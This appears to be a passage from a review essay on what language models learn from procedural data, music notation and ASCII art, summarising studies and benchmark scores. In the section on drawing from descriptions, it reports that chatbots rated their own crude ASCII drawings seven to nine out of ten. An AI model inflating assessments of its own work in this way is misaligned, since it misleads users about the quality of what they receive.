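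The benefit of a better start is harder to separate from the benefit of shared structure, because whatever a model learns in the first stage can reach the second only through its weights. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested whether the exact arrangement of the weights matters or only their general size. Their first-stage data came from simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or producing balanced brackets. They began with tiny two-layer models that had to find one value in a list of 30 labelled values. Accuracy was about 10% without a first stage and 98% after training on balanced brackets.

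They then destroyed the structure in two ways. Shuffling the tokens within each first-stage sequence, which keeps the symbols but removes the pattern, returned performance to the level of a model with no first stage. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their values but removes their arrangement, also reduced performance sharply. Making the model's attention more selective, a side effect of the first stage, didn't reproduce the benefit on its own. So the gain on these tasks depended on something specific the model had learned.

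The first stage of training also had to suit the task. Training first on automata raised accuracy on adding numbers with reversed digits from 76% to 91%, while training first on removing duplicates from lists lowered it to 45%. A generally better starting point would not explain both the gain and so large a loss.

Jiang and colleagues ran these shuffling tests on small models and artificial tasks, so the tests don't show why similar data helps with real text. After training first on 2.1 million tokens of such sequences, a model needed only 55% of the usual 655 million or so tokens of text to reach the same loss on C4. It needed 67% on code with comments and, after a longer first stage, 86% on maths problems. The benefit persisted in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. When the researchers carried over only some of the trained layers, plain code gained most from the attention layers, which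 move information between positions, and English gained most from the other layers, which process each position separately. This difference is better explained by shared structure than by a general improvement in the weights.

In Veitsman and colleagues' experiment, training a model first on independent random numbers, which have no pattern to learn, slightly lowered its later loss on language. Some of the gain from any first stage therefore probably comes from a better starting point rather than from learned patterns. The team also found that the models that gained most changed their weights least while learning language (a correlation of 0.96 across the conditions). They interpret this as evidence that the first stage had put the models in a favourable region, but the same correlation would be expected whether the gain came from learned patterns or only from a better starting point.

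Most of the evidence favours shared structure as the main explanation, with a small contribution from the starting weights, but "structure" is still loosely defined. Veitsman and colleagues found that giving their artificial grammar a realistic spread of common and rare words made no difference, and that noisier automata lost their advantage as training on language continued. Lee and colleagues found that code benefits from simpler automata than web text does. Nobody can yet predict which other abilities will improve when a model learns a new kind of sequence, such as tablature or chess records.

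## Music written as text

Developers collect code deliberately to train language models, but most musical notation still seems to be included by accident, from fan sites, forums and folk-tune archives. Software can check whether a tune follows the rules of its notation, but not whether it is good music.

### The forms music takes

Here is one bar of melody, the notes G, B, D and B, in three common forms:

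```
ABC             G B d B |

guitar tab      B|---0-3-0-|
                G|-0-------|

MIDI as text    [67,480,90,0], [71,480,90,480],
                [74,480,90,960], [71,480,90,1440]
```

In ABC, lower-case letters mark the higher octave. The tab shows two of the six strings, with 0 for an open string, and like most tabs it omits note lengths. MIDI is the format in which keyboards and music programs exchange notes. A MIDI file is binary, so someone has to convert its events to text before a text model can use them. Each bracket above gives a pitch from 0 to 127, a length in ticks (480 to the beat), a loudness and a starting time. Veitsman and colleagues' experiment used piano music written as a similar sequence of numbers.

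Drum tabs and chord sheets depend on columns:

```
hi-hat  |x-x-x-x-x-x-x-x-|
snare   |----o-------o---|
bass    |o-------o-------|

G                 C      G
Twinkle, twinkle, little star
```

A cleaning program that collapses each run of spaces into one would keep the three chord names in order but remove the alignment that shows which words they belong to. The drum tab would survive because dashes hold its columns in place. But drums that sound together are on different lines, so a model has to count characters to tell that the first hi-hat and the first bass drum coincide.

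Most researchers who test language models on music use ABC because it is compact. MusicXML, the usual format for exchanging full scores, takes eight lines for a single note. In *GPT-2 Folk Music*, an account of a 2019 experiment, Gwern reports that nearly every ABC folk tune fits within GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens, whereas a MIDI file converted to text averages about 10,000. Guitar tablature, the notation people showed off in 2020, has had much less attention.

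### What a four-bar tune requires

This invented tune has a melody and a bass line:

```
X:1
T:Example
M:4/4
L:1/4
K:G
V:1
G B d B | c e d2 | G B d B | A F G2 |]
V:2 clef=bass
G,4 | C,2 D,2 | G,4 | D,2 G,2 |]
```

`M` gives four beats to the bar, `L` makes a plain letter one beat long, and `K` sets the key of G major, in which every F is sharp. A digit multiplies a note's length, and a comma lowers it by an octave. Some features of the tune can be checked in one place, while others need more of the text:

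| Feature | In this tune | What a reader has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Beats per bar | every bar adds up to four | one bar and the header |
| Notes in the key | no note has a sharp, flat or natural sign of its own | one note and the header |
| Repetition | bar 3 repeats bar 1 | two bars of the melody |
| Phrase | bars 1–2 stop on D, which sounds open, and bars 3–4 answer on G | the whole melody |
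| Cadence (the closing formula) | F sharp rises to G as the bass moves from D to G | the last bar of both voices |
| Harmony between voices | each bass note fits the melody above it | matching bars on different lines |

If the last bar of the melody were `B d c2`, it would still have four beats and no notes outside the key, but the tune would end on C and sound unfinished. Staying in key is also very easy in ABC, because a plain letter always stands for a note in the key that the header sets. With MIDI numbers, a model has to learn to write 66 for F sharp instead of 65.

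When people say that a model "knows music", they often combine several abilities, including knowing musical facts and writing valid notation. A model can learn musical facts from prose, such as that G major has one sharp, without having seen any tunes. Questions with textbook answers are enough to test this knowledge. To test whether a model can write valid notation, researchers can have it write new pieces, run them through a parser, and add up the beats in each bar, since some parsers accept bars that are too short.

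Evidence that a model has learned musical structure is harder to get. The piece must be new to the model, and its title and header must not reveal the answer. The model should then identify the phrases and chords, or assign a higher probability to the real continuation than to wrong ones that are equally valid notation. If the model composes, researchers also have to check that it isn't copying.

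### Musical facts

The models in this part and the next two had no further training on music beyond whatever their developers' own corpora and post-training contained.

In *Towards the Generation of Musical Explanations with GPT-3*, Krol, Llano and McCormack (2022) asked GPT-3 for the notes of five keys, and it got four right. When they gave it the notes and asked for the key, it got only three out of eight right, even with worked examples in the prompt. In all eight answers, it gave the first note in the list as the home note of the key, which is a good guess for a scale written in order but not for shuffled notes. In an imaginary interview about a song it had supposedly composed, GPT-3 wrote that the key of E had seven flats, although it had correctly listed the four sharps of E major when asked for the notes of that key.

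GPT-4 showed a similar gap on MusicTheoryBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that *ChatMusician* (2024) introduced. A college music teacher wrote them from textbooks and exam papers. Of the questions used for scoring, 269 test knowledge of topics such as chords, instruments and music history. The other 98 test reasoning, for instance working out a scale from a few notes of ABC. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs "Reason" in Music?*, compare GPT-4's scores with those of three chat models of about 7 billion weights:

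| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering at once | 58.2% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 68.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemma-7B, answering at once | 45.7% | 31.6% |
| Gemma-7B, step by step | 36.1% | 17.3% |

Guessing would score 25%. With 98 questions, luck can easily move a score by four or five points, so GPT-4's first reasoning score could be the result of guessing, and Gemma's lead over it is weak evidence that Gemma reasons better. GPT-4's score with step-by-step reasoning probably reflects more than luck. Its knowledge scores are well above chance with or without it, as expected of a model trained on a lot of prose about music.

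### Valid notation

On 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the developer Adrian Holovaty asked it for "Happy Birthday" in ABC notation (Holovaty, 2022, *Adventures in generating music via ChatGPT text prompts*). ChatGPT wrote a proper header with the right title, but the music began `C C G G | A A G |`, which is "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". The header specified four beats to the bar, but only four of the 16 bars had them. The last G of that opening, for example, should last two beats, but ChatGPT left out the `2` that marks its length. Holovaty suspected that ChatGPT had confused the ABC format with the "ABC song", which has the same melody as "Twinkle, Twinkle", but telling it this made no difference.

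ChatGPT did better with MusicXML. It produced a recognisable start to "Mary Had a Little Lamb", though with the wrong key signature. The file broke off before the closing tags, probably because of a length limit. Holovaty suggests that ChatGPT did better because MusicXML is more widely used.

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 study of an early GPT-4 by Microsoft researchers, includes tunes that the model wrote in ABC. *ChatMusician* cites the study as a sign that OpenAI's models had musical abilities, but a few printed tunes can't show how often a model succeeds. *MuseCoco* (2023) compares GPT-4 with a system that composes from written descriptions. GPT-4's prompt had to include an example of ABC, because without one the model wrote in several styles of ABC. A standard music library couldn't process some of them, so a failed parse may be due to the software rather than an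 error in the tune.

Zhou and colleagues had models compose music to given chords, melodies or forms. The three smaller models produced playable notation less than half the time on every task, while GPT-4 did better.

In *From One-Shot Generation to Incremental Music Composition*, Fernandes, Briot and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024. They had it write Irish tunes and then edit them by adding chords, rewriting chosen bars or changing the key. In 1,750 attempts, 1,234 answers contained ABC that software could extract, and only 514 (29% of attempts) passed the syntax check. The model couldn't reliably write valid ABC, but its valid answers were often close to what was requested, scoring an average of 0.72 out of 1 overall and 0.85 for changing the key of a melody.

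### Musical structure

A model can seem to understand a piece by reading its header. GPT-3 correctly gave the key and time signature of a waltz composed by Krol or a colleague, but both appear in the ABC header. In *Exploring Real-Time Music-to-Image Systems for Creative Inspiration in Music Creation* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo listed the correct features of a piece given without its title, though many of those features also came straight from the header.

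GPT-3 had more trouble with the notes themselves. It described staccato (short, detached) notes in a section that had none. It also described the third section's melody as more complex, although that section mostly repeated the second an octave higher.

GPT-4 was better but still unreliable. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, musicians rated its answers out of ten, giving it 10.0 for following instructions, 6.5 for finding the motif (a short recurring idea) and 5.0 for identifying the form. In the published example, GPT-4 was asked to compose with a given motif and two-part form, but it only repeated the material it was given.

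#### Learning from GPT-4's own music

Shin and Kaneko (2025), in *Large Language Models' Internal Perception of Symbolic Music*, tested GPT-4 indirectly. They had it write 16,250 eight-bar pieces as lists of MIDI events, covering 13 genres and 25 styles. Each piece had a melody, chords, bass and drums. They then trained small networks on this music alone and tested them on existing MIDI files. Anything useful that a network learned about real jazz, for example, must have come from the pieces GPT-4 wrote.

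The network trained to recognise genres scored 0.453 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-4 scored 0.150 when it classified the real files directly. Networks trained on the real music scored between 0.627 and 0.784. GPT-4's score may understate its ability, because Shin and Kaneko counted only exact matches with the label.

The reported score for guessing is 0.077, or one in 13, but this baseline is too low if some genres are much more common than others. The measure weights each genre by its frequency, so if one genre made up 60% of the files, a classifier that always named it would score 0.45. A score of 0.453 therefore isn't convincing on its own.

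Their melody test doesn't have this problem. A second network was given a phrase and had to pick its real continuation from 50 candidates. It ranked the right one first 8.5% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing and 54.5 to 97.5% for networks trained on real melodies. So GPT-4's melodies had some structure, but very little.

Shin and Kaneko also made the test harder by fixing the tempo and metre and allowing only three note lengths and three drum sounds, which they admit doesn't suit many of the genres. They describe GPT-4 as having had no explicit musical training, but that can't mean its training data contained no music, since web text includes plenty of notation and theory. The results are therefore better evidence of what GPT-4 learned from incidental musical content than of what it could invent from prose.

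#### Reading whole scores

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Musical Score Understanding Benchmark*, tested how well models read complete scores. Their benchmark has 1,800 questions about 150 classical scores, with three questions per score at each of four levels. Level 1 covers facts from the start of the score, such as the key and tempo. Level 2 is about details in a particular bar, level 3 about chords and cadences, and level 4 about texture, themes and form. The models read either ABC or a PDF of the printed score:

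| Model and input | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ABC | 65.3% | 56.0% | 38.7% | 37.8% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5, ABC | 62.0% | 50.2% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 47.3% |
| Claude Opus 4, ABC | 57.1% | 36.9% | 35.6% | 35.6% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 4, PDF | 25.3% | 21.8% | 30.4% | 19.3% | 24.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score on ABC, and Claude Opus 4 had the best on PDFs. Models often lost track of their position in the PDFs and described the wrong bar. These scores are from 2025, and developers have released stronger models since.

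Dai and colleagues also counted the scores on which a model answered every question correctly. About a quarter to a third of scores passed level 1, fewer than a tenth also passed level 2, and almost none passed level 3 as well. Independent errors would produce roughly the same decline. At Gemini's accuracy, they would result in 28% of scores passing level 1, 5% passing the first two levels and 0.3% passing the first three.

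Three models judged the answers by majority vote, and two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were also the top scorers on ABC. Dai and colleagues found no significant difference between the models' verdicts and human judges' verdicts. Models may still be unable to get full marks, because some reference answers are debatable. For one sample question about the ornament on a note, the reference answer is "passing note, neighbour note", which many musicians wouldn't call ornaments.

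A bigger worry is that most of the pieces are famous. A model trained on programme notes for a Beethoven sonata may identify where the second theme enters without analysing the score. To check for this, Dai and colleagues gave four small models only the titles. The models scored between 10% and 30% at each level, which Dai and colleagues take as evidence that models depend on the musical notes.

That conclusion is too strong. Qwen3-4B scored 23 to 30% per level when given only the titles, but 9 to 20% in the main test, which included the ABC notation. The figures may not be strictly comparable, because the title-only percentages seem to be based on a smaller set of 90 questions per level. Still, the small models could evidently answer a fair number of questions without the music, and larger models have probably learned much more about famous works. Testing models on new compositions would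 settle the matter.

### Models with further training on music

Models improve a great deal after training on music, but their results say little about what web text alone teaches.

In 2019, Gwern trained the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million weights, on ABC tunes from two folk-music sites, eventually using 205,304 different tunes. The model's tunes repeated themes and ended properly, which Gwern considered an improvement over an older kind of network. Bob Sturm, who had built that earlier system, called two of five early samples plausible. Every title that Gwern checked came from the training data, but the melodies were mostly not copies. When Gwern trained the model further on the first of the two sites, its output overlapped heavily with existing tunes, so he went back to an earlier version. He concluded that GPT-2's training on English had been largely useless for this task.

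Zhang and Callison-Burch (2023), in *Language Models are Drummers*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained GPT-3 on only 373 drum performances, written as text with one line per sixteenth of a bar and one character per drum, so that drums played together appear side by side. They then gave the model two bars to continue for up to 14 more.

One of the two researchers, a trained drummer, judged the results without being told which came from people. Out of 35 performances in each group, he found a steady rhythmic idea with some variation in 32 by people, 29 by the largest GPT-3 model and 15 by the smallest. Fills, the short flourishes that break up a pattern, appeared in 30 of the human performances, 13 by the large model and 10 by the small one.

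Zhang and Callison-Burch argue that language training is necessary because a network with no earlier training produced the same sequence whatever the opening. But that network had only a quarter as many weights as the smallest GPT-3, and 373 files are very few to learn from. GPT-3 had also presumably seen drum tabs on the web. Its advantage could have come from those tabs, or from a general skill at continuing patterns that has little to do with language.

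ChatMusician is a version of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model trained further on about 4 billion tokens. About 18% of this data was music scores, and the rest included text about music, ordinary prose, maths and code. ChatMusician beat Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on MusicTheoryBench. Its developers also report that its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was slightly higher after this training.

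Kumar, Karystinaios and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Pretrained LLMs Go in Symbolic Music?*, compared ChatMusician with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before and after training on ABC. They used two measures of musical fit, both better when lower: perplexity on real pieces, and Fréchet Music Distance, which compares the overall character of generated pieces with that of real ones. These are the results on short pieces from two collections:

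| Model | ABC tunes: perplexity | ABC tunes: distance | PDMX scores: perplexity | PDMX scores: distance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, unmodified | 28.2 | 467 | 9.0 | 320 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1, trained on short pieces | 9.3 | 265 | 3.7 | 350 | 0.29 |
| ChatMusician | 9.0 | 172 | 3.5 | 298 | 0.24 |

On the PDMX scores, training made Llama much better at predicting the next token, but the pieces it generated were further from the real ones than before training. Either the model improved at local prediction without learning to compose a whole piece, or the distance is a poor measure. Kumar and colleagues doubt that either metric captures musical quality.

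They also trained Llama to prefer real pieces to copies that they had damaged by changing the key, swapping notes and deleting lines. After this training on short pieces, perplexity on the ABC tunes rose to 517. The model may have learned to tell real music from damaged music, but it became worse at predicting the tunes.

The general knowledge score fell to nearly 0.25, the score expected from guessing. This contradicts the slight gain that ChatMusician's developers reported for that model. Differences in how the two teams ran the test might explain the discrepancy.

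Fernandes and colleagues trained the same Llama model on about 496,000 dialogues built from Irish tunes. After training, 1,739 of its 1,750 answers passed the syntax check, up from 514, and the average score of the valid ones rose from 0.72 to 0.98. When the model added chords, it left 4,639 of 4,644 melody bars unchanged. Irish tunes resemble each other, and 28% of real tunes outside the training set overlapped heavily with the training data. The model's tunes were no more likely to do so.

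These results show that a model with 8 billion parameters can learn to write and edit ABC very reliably. However, most of the edits follow exact rules, and Fernandes and colleagues make no claim about the quality of the music.

### Scarce notation, awkward tokens or no sound

One explanation for the failures of unmodified models is that the web has too little notation. Gwern's collection, which included half of the largest ABC archive he found, came to 81 megabytes. Even at one token per byte, that would be only 0.0014% of the text in Olmo 3's first training stage. If scarcity is the cause, training on more notation should help, even without changing the tokeniser or adding recordings. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, this improved syntax.

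Scarcity would also explain why models learn some features of notation before others. Every ABC tune has a header and bar lines, so these have a much higher utility, in Huang and colleagues' sense, than any particular kind of cadence. Krol and colleagues point to a shortage of texts in which composers explain their choices passage by passage. A model trained on few such texts might continue a tune well but answer questions about it badly.

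Part of the problem may be that plain questions don't bring out everything models have learned. Dai and colleagues substantially improved small models by training them on just 90 scores, too few to teach much harmony. The training may have taught the models to use what they had already learned, or only to phrase answers the way the judges preferred.

If tokenisation is the problem, rewriting the same music with other characters should help even if the amount of music stays the same. Gwern's first model kept putting stray spaces into its tunes, and feedback on its samples never fixed this. His collaborator Shawn Presser suspected GPT-2's tokeniser, which is designed for text spaced like English. ABC doesn't need spaces between notes, so Gwern deleted them all and retrained the model. The errors disappeared.

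Awkward tokens can't be the whole explanation. Fernandes and colleagues got nearly perfect syntax without a special tokeniser. Awkward tokens should also make single notes at least as hard to read as whole passages, yet the two best models in Dai and colleagues' test did much better on details in one bar than on harmony or form. Fernandes and colleagues, like Kumar and colleagues, suggest trying a tokeniser designed for ABC, but neither team has tested one.

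MusicBERT's performance counts against the third explanation, that text models struggle with music because they are trained without audio. MusicBERT was also trained only on symbols. Zhang and Callison-Burch note that its developers first trained it on more than a million songs in symbolic form. After training on the target data, it had the best scores in Shin and Kaneko's comparison. It chose the right continuation of a melody 97.5% of the time.

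Sound should matter more for what notation leaves out, such as tone colour, the exact timing of a swing rhythm, or which of two correct endings people prefer. Testing this would require training two otherwise identical models, one with recordings and one without, and comparing them on written music, which none of these studies did.

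## ASCII art and drawing by code

ASCII art depends on the position of each character even more than a drum tab does. A language model receives the drawing as a single sequence of tokens and has to infer which characters line up vertically. Models can also draw by writing a program that other software turns into an image, which avoids much of this difficulty.

### A grid in a single line

Here is a small house:

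```
 ________
|        |
|  o  o  |
|   __   |
|__|  |__|
```

It is ten characters wide, and an invisible newline character ends each line. If the top line includes its final space, all the lines have the same length. Counting rows and columns from zero, the character in row *r* and column *c* of a drawing *W* characters wide then has this position in the file:

```
position = r × (W + 1) + c
```

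The cell directly below comes *W* + 1 characters later, which is 11 in this drawing. The cell below and to the left comes *W* characters later, and the one below and to the right comes *W* + 2 characters later. Walls and sloping roofs therefore have a regular spacing that a program could find by counting. But people often leave out the spaces at the ends of lines, and then the spacing changes from line to line. Without the last space of the roof, the cells below it are 10 characters away instead of 11.

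Tokens make the spacing irregular even when the lines are complete. Suppose a simple tokeniser turns each run of identical characters into one token. The second line of the house then has four tokens (wall, eight spaces, wall, newline), and the third line has eight. Following each wall down the page gives these distances:

| Step down | Characters | Tokens, left wall | Tokens, right wall |
|---|---|---|---|
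| Line 2 to line 3 | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| Line 3 to line 4 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Line 4 to line 5 | 11 | 6 | 8 |

Real tokenisers do not split ASCII art neatly. *ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) includes a small drawing of a dog that a tokeniser splits into 13 tokens, whose boundaries are unrelated to the lines above and below.

A model can attend to any earlier token, but to find the one directly above, it has to add up the widths of the tokens on each line. When drawing, it has to do this before choosing each token. After `|  o  o`, which fills seven columns, the right wall of the house needs two spaces before it. On the next line, `|   __` fills six columns, so the wall needs three. The wrong number of spaces shifts the rest of the line. The model also has to write the roof first, which fixes the width of the house before it has placed the windows or the door.

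All of this assumes that the spaces survived the cleaning of the web pages, which often removes them.

### Recognising a drawing from its characters

Early tests are consistent with this account. Bayani (2023), in *Testing the Depth of ChatGPT's Comprehension via Cross-Modal Tasks Based on ASCII-Art*, gave GPT-3.5 random drawings of up to 14 boxes on a grid of 24 by 24 characters. The model had to say which of three other drawings showed the same boxes after some change. Apart from any added noise, all the options contained the same number of each character, so the model couldn't find the answer by counting characters.

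For comparison, Bayani also picked the option with the smallest edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Each row below rests on about 400 trials per setting, and guessing would score 33.3%:

| Change to the drawing | GPT-3.5 | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 100% |
| Moved on the page | 90.5% | 39.0% |
| Turned by 90 degrees | 34.0–35.2% | 29.9–32.3% |
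| Doubled or halved in size | 31.5–42.4% | 98.5–100% |
| Stray characters added | 39.9–44.0% | 100% |

Moving a drawing changes the spaces around it but not the order of the characters within each line. Bayani suggests that GPT-3.5 handled moved drawings because indented text is so common in its training data. Rotating a drawing turns its columns into lines, and the model did no better than guessing on rotated drawings.

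The effect of the stray characters is more surprising, because they replaced only spaces and left every box where it was. In the mildest version, only 4% of the spaces changed, which would hardly confuse a person. But a stray character in the middle of a run of spaces changes how the run is split into tokens, which may be why such a small change did so much damage.

Bayani also showed GPT-3.5 human-drawn pictures of animals and machines and asked it to name a highlighted part, such as a tail or a wheel, again from three options. Average accuracy for the five kinds of picture ranged from 38% to 48%. This is weak evidence of recognition because the prompt included worked examples and a part's position gives clues to its name, since heads are usually near the top and wheels near the bottom.

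Later models do better. ASCIIEval has 3,526 drawings of 359 concepts, all by human artists. For each drawing, the model picks one of four labels. Jia and colleagues removed words from the drawings and took the wrong labels from the same group as the right one, so the choices for a drawing of an animal are all animals. People scored 98.3% on samples of these questions.

Luo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *ASCIIBench*, collected 5,135 drawings in 752 classes from one online gallery and also offered four labels. Both teams tested models on the characters, on an image of the drawing, and on both together. These are scores averaged over concepts or classes:

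| Benchmark and model | Text | Image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCIIEval: GPT-5 | 55.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| ASCIIEval: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| ASCIIEval: GPT-4o | 43.4% | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| ASCIIEval: Claude Opus 4 | 31.3% | 40.4% | 36.7% |
| ASCIIBench: GPT-4o | 80.2% | 82.2% | 79.7% |
| ASCIIBench: GPT-4o-mini | 77.6% | 77.8% | 77.6% |
| ASCIIBench: GPT-5-mini | 62.4% | 84.1% | 73.8% |
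| ASCIIBench: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.0% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

Luo and colleagues tested three more models on text alone. GPT-3.5 scored 33.5%, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 31.9%, and its base version 25.1%, which is what guessing would give.

GPT-4o scored 43% from text on ASCIIEval and 80% on the other benchmark, where guessing would score 25% on either. The wrong answers in ASCIIEval are close to the right ones, which probably explains some of the gap. Models may also have seen many of the drawings before, since both teams used public galleries. Neither explains why GPT-4o-mini beat the newer GPT-5-mini by 15 points on text. The absolute scores are therefore hard to interpret, but on both benchmarks models generally do better with an image. In the table, adding the characters to the image never helped.

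In Jia and colleagues' tests, models given drawings as text did best on small ones, while models given them as images did best on large ones. In a small drawing, recognisable features such as a dog's eyes and nose fit into a few neighbouring characters. A model can learn to associate that string with dogs without learning which characters are above which others. In a large drawing, the outline extends over many lines, so no short string identifies the subject.

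Jia and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the text of nearly 12,000 further labelled drawings, but its score stayed near chance (26.2%, compared with 28.3% before). Training on 6,309 explanations by GPT-5, which describe the drawings piece by piece, raised its score to 35.7%. The team thinks the model learned to combine fragments it could already identify, and doubts that it learned to see.

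Training on images of the drawings had a much larger effect. A small model from the Qwen2.5-VL family, which accepts images, rose from 34.8% to 75.8%. The two models differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, the large gain with images suggests that the labelled drawings were neither too few nor too noisy to learn from. The result supports Jia and colleagues' suspicion that tokenisation is the bottleneck, though they didn't test another way of feeding in the characters.

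### Letters that hide the shape

An image preserves the layout but can cause a different problem. In *Text Speaks Louder than Vision*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took 100 words with negative meanings, such as "BAD", and drew each one in large letters made of smaller characters. They used seven kinds of small characters, from solid blocks to lines of cheerful poetry. They then asked five models that accept images to classify each picture's emotional tone as positive, neutral or negative. They counted "negative" as correct because the large word was negative.

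GPT-4o got every picture right when blocks or simple symbols formed the letters. It got 60% right with digits, 4% with random letters, and none with positive words or poems. But it got 88% right with emojis, perhaps because it treats them as parts of a picture and not as writing. The other four models did worse overall and failed on every picture made of symbols, digits, letters, words or poems.

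The question isn't quite fair, since "positive" is a reasonable description of a picture full of the word "love". But the models' explanations often mentioned only the small characters. Wang and colleagues also showed GPT-4o each word in plain form next to the version made of characters and asked how similar they looked. With this help, it recognised the large word in 55% of the pictures made of random letters, but still in none of those made of poetry.

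Jia and colleagues found a related effect with ordinary ASCII art. Open models that were better at reading text in images tended to be worse at recognising the drawings. Shrinking the image until the characters blurred raised the untrained Qwen2.5-VL model's score from 34.8% to 52.3%. The model had evidently been processing the characters as text instead of recognising the shape they formed.

### Drawing with characters

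To draw, a model has to plan the layout as well as read it. When Bayani asked GPT-3.5 to copy box drawings, it reproduced nearly all of them exactly. In another 30 trials, it had to remove the empty space above and to the left of the boxes without changing anything else, and only three results were very close to correct. In most of the others, the model lost some boxes or shifted parts of their walls, though the drawing was still recognisable. The model can copy a drawing one token at a time, but to move it left, it has to remove the same number of spaces from every line.

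Drawing from a description was worse in 2023. The blog AI Weirdness asked several chatbots to draw pictures and rate each one. ChatGPT's giraffe looked like a skull on a snake's neck with three tiny legs. Its running unicorn, which looked like a stretched chickpea, got nine out of ten. Asked for a longer horn on another unicorn, ChatGPT put the same figure on a long, thin tripod and raised the rating from eight to nine. No rating was below seven, so the chatbots were probably imitating how people talk about art rather than judging the drawings.

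Luo and colleagues tried to measure drawing on a larger scale. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o draw five pictures for each class, then turned the drawings into images and compared them using CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with captions. If the drawings are good and CLIP can recognize them, CLIP should score two pictures of the same thing as more similar than two pictures of different things.

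A pair of pictures from the same class was more similar than a pair from different classes only about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure rose to 83% when the team kept only the classes whose pictures closely resembled each other, but choosing classes this way nearly guarantees a rise. The paper attributes the weak result to the drawings in one place and to CLIP in another. Its measurements can't show which is responsible, but having people judge the pictures could.

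### Forty Three, BREAKFAST and PREFAB

Large lettering is useful for testing whether a model understands what it draws, because the drawing spells out the correct answer. The researcher Jacob Pfau gave GPT-4o the top four lines of "Forty Three" in large letters made with an online generator. GPT-4o could continue the drawing but couldn't say what it spelled, even with 25 examples in the prompt. Pfau took this as a sign that the model knew the words but couldn't express them.

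Gwern disagreed. He thought GPT-4o had ignored the input and reproduced a drawing from its training data, as models usually did when asked for ASCII art. He also pointed out that most ASCII art online is unlabeled, so models have little chance to learn what it depicts. Part of the dispute came from a display error. The chat page had probably interpreted pairs of underscores as italics markup, which made upright strokes look like slashes and the output look unrelated to the input.

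Pfau replied that GPT-4 could also complete random strings of letters. This is good evidence that the model wasn't reciting whole words, because nobody is likely to have posted those strings. But it doesn't show that the model can read, because a model could learn which lower half belongs to each upper half, letter by letter, without connecting either half to the ordinary letter.

His next test addressed this with a font in which E and F have the same top four lines and differ only at the bottom. Given the top of BREAKFAST, GPT-4o completed both letters correctly. The top lines alone couldn't distinguish them, so it seemed to be using English spelling.

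The model might have memorised the BREAKFAST drawing, so the test doesn't show whether it can produce one by itself. Gwern noted that the generator had been online for more than 17 years, and that there is far more ASCII art on the web than people expect. Pfau searched for "breakfast" and was surprised to find a very similar drawing.

PREFAB is a less common word, and English spelling still favours PREF over PREE, but GPT-4o wrote PREE. Pfau then changed his mind and concluded that the model had learned letter shapes in a general way but probably didn't connect them with words. The failure fits that conclusion, since a model that can't use the word might choose E every time because it is the more common letter. Pfau acknowledged that this was only one trial.

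He later reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two similar tests with rare words or phrases. If each test had at least one ambiguous letter, a model could pass both by guessing up to one time in four. A convincing test would use a newly designed font and a few hundred rare words, about half with an F in the ambiguous position and the rest with an E. No existing generator could have produced those drawings, and a model that always chose E would score only about half.

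### Drawing with a program

In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to draw with code instead of character grids. The models wrote programs to draw simple shapes, 1,000 common objects and 1,000 scenes taken from photo captions, using four programming tools, including TikZ, a drawing language for LaTeX.

The drawings included a row of bicycles and a birthday cake in the shape of a car. Their quality fell as the subjects became more complicated, and they lacked texture and precise shapes. The models also struggled with digits and with exact arrangements of several shapes. The team used a text-only version of GPT-4, but OpenAI built GPT-4 to accept images as well as text, so GPT-3.5's drawings are safer evidence of what models can learn from text alone.

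Recognition was much harder. Sharma and colleagues had people sketch objects and scenes in an interface that recorded their strokes as code. The models then had to choose each drawing's subject from five options, so guessing would score 20%. On 162 objects, GPT-3.5 scored 22.8% and GPT-4 23.4%, and luck could explain both scores. On 113 scenes, GPT-3.5 scored 38.0%, clearly above chance, while GPT-4 scored 21.2%.

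A model asked to draw a bicycle starts from the word, and it can learn from prose that bicycles have two wheels, a frame and handlebars. Recognizing a person's sketch is harder because the model gets a list of coordinates without names or comments and has to work out the shape from the numbers. People also draw the same object in many different ways, so the model can't rely on a standard version.

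Unlike the chatbots that drew unicorns, the models could improve their code. Without showing the model any images, Sharma and colleagues repeatedly told it that its program didn't represent the subject well and asked it to do better. After 20 rounds, GPT-3.5's drawings came close to GPT-4's in quality as measured by CLIP. They also scored higher than the best of 20 separate attempts, so the gain didn't come merely from trying many times.

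Sharma and colleagues also used the drawings to train a vision model. The model first learned, without labels, from images made by blending the language models' drawings. The researchers then trained only its last layer to sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. It got 36.2% right, compared with 4.4% for a network that skipped the first stage and 55.6% for one that first learned from real photographs. The drawings must therefore contain some of the visual structure that photographs have.

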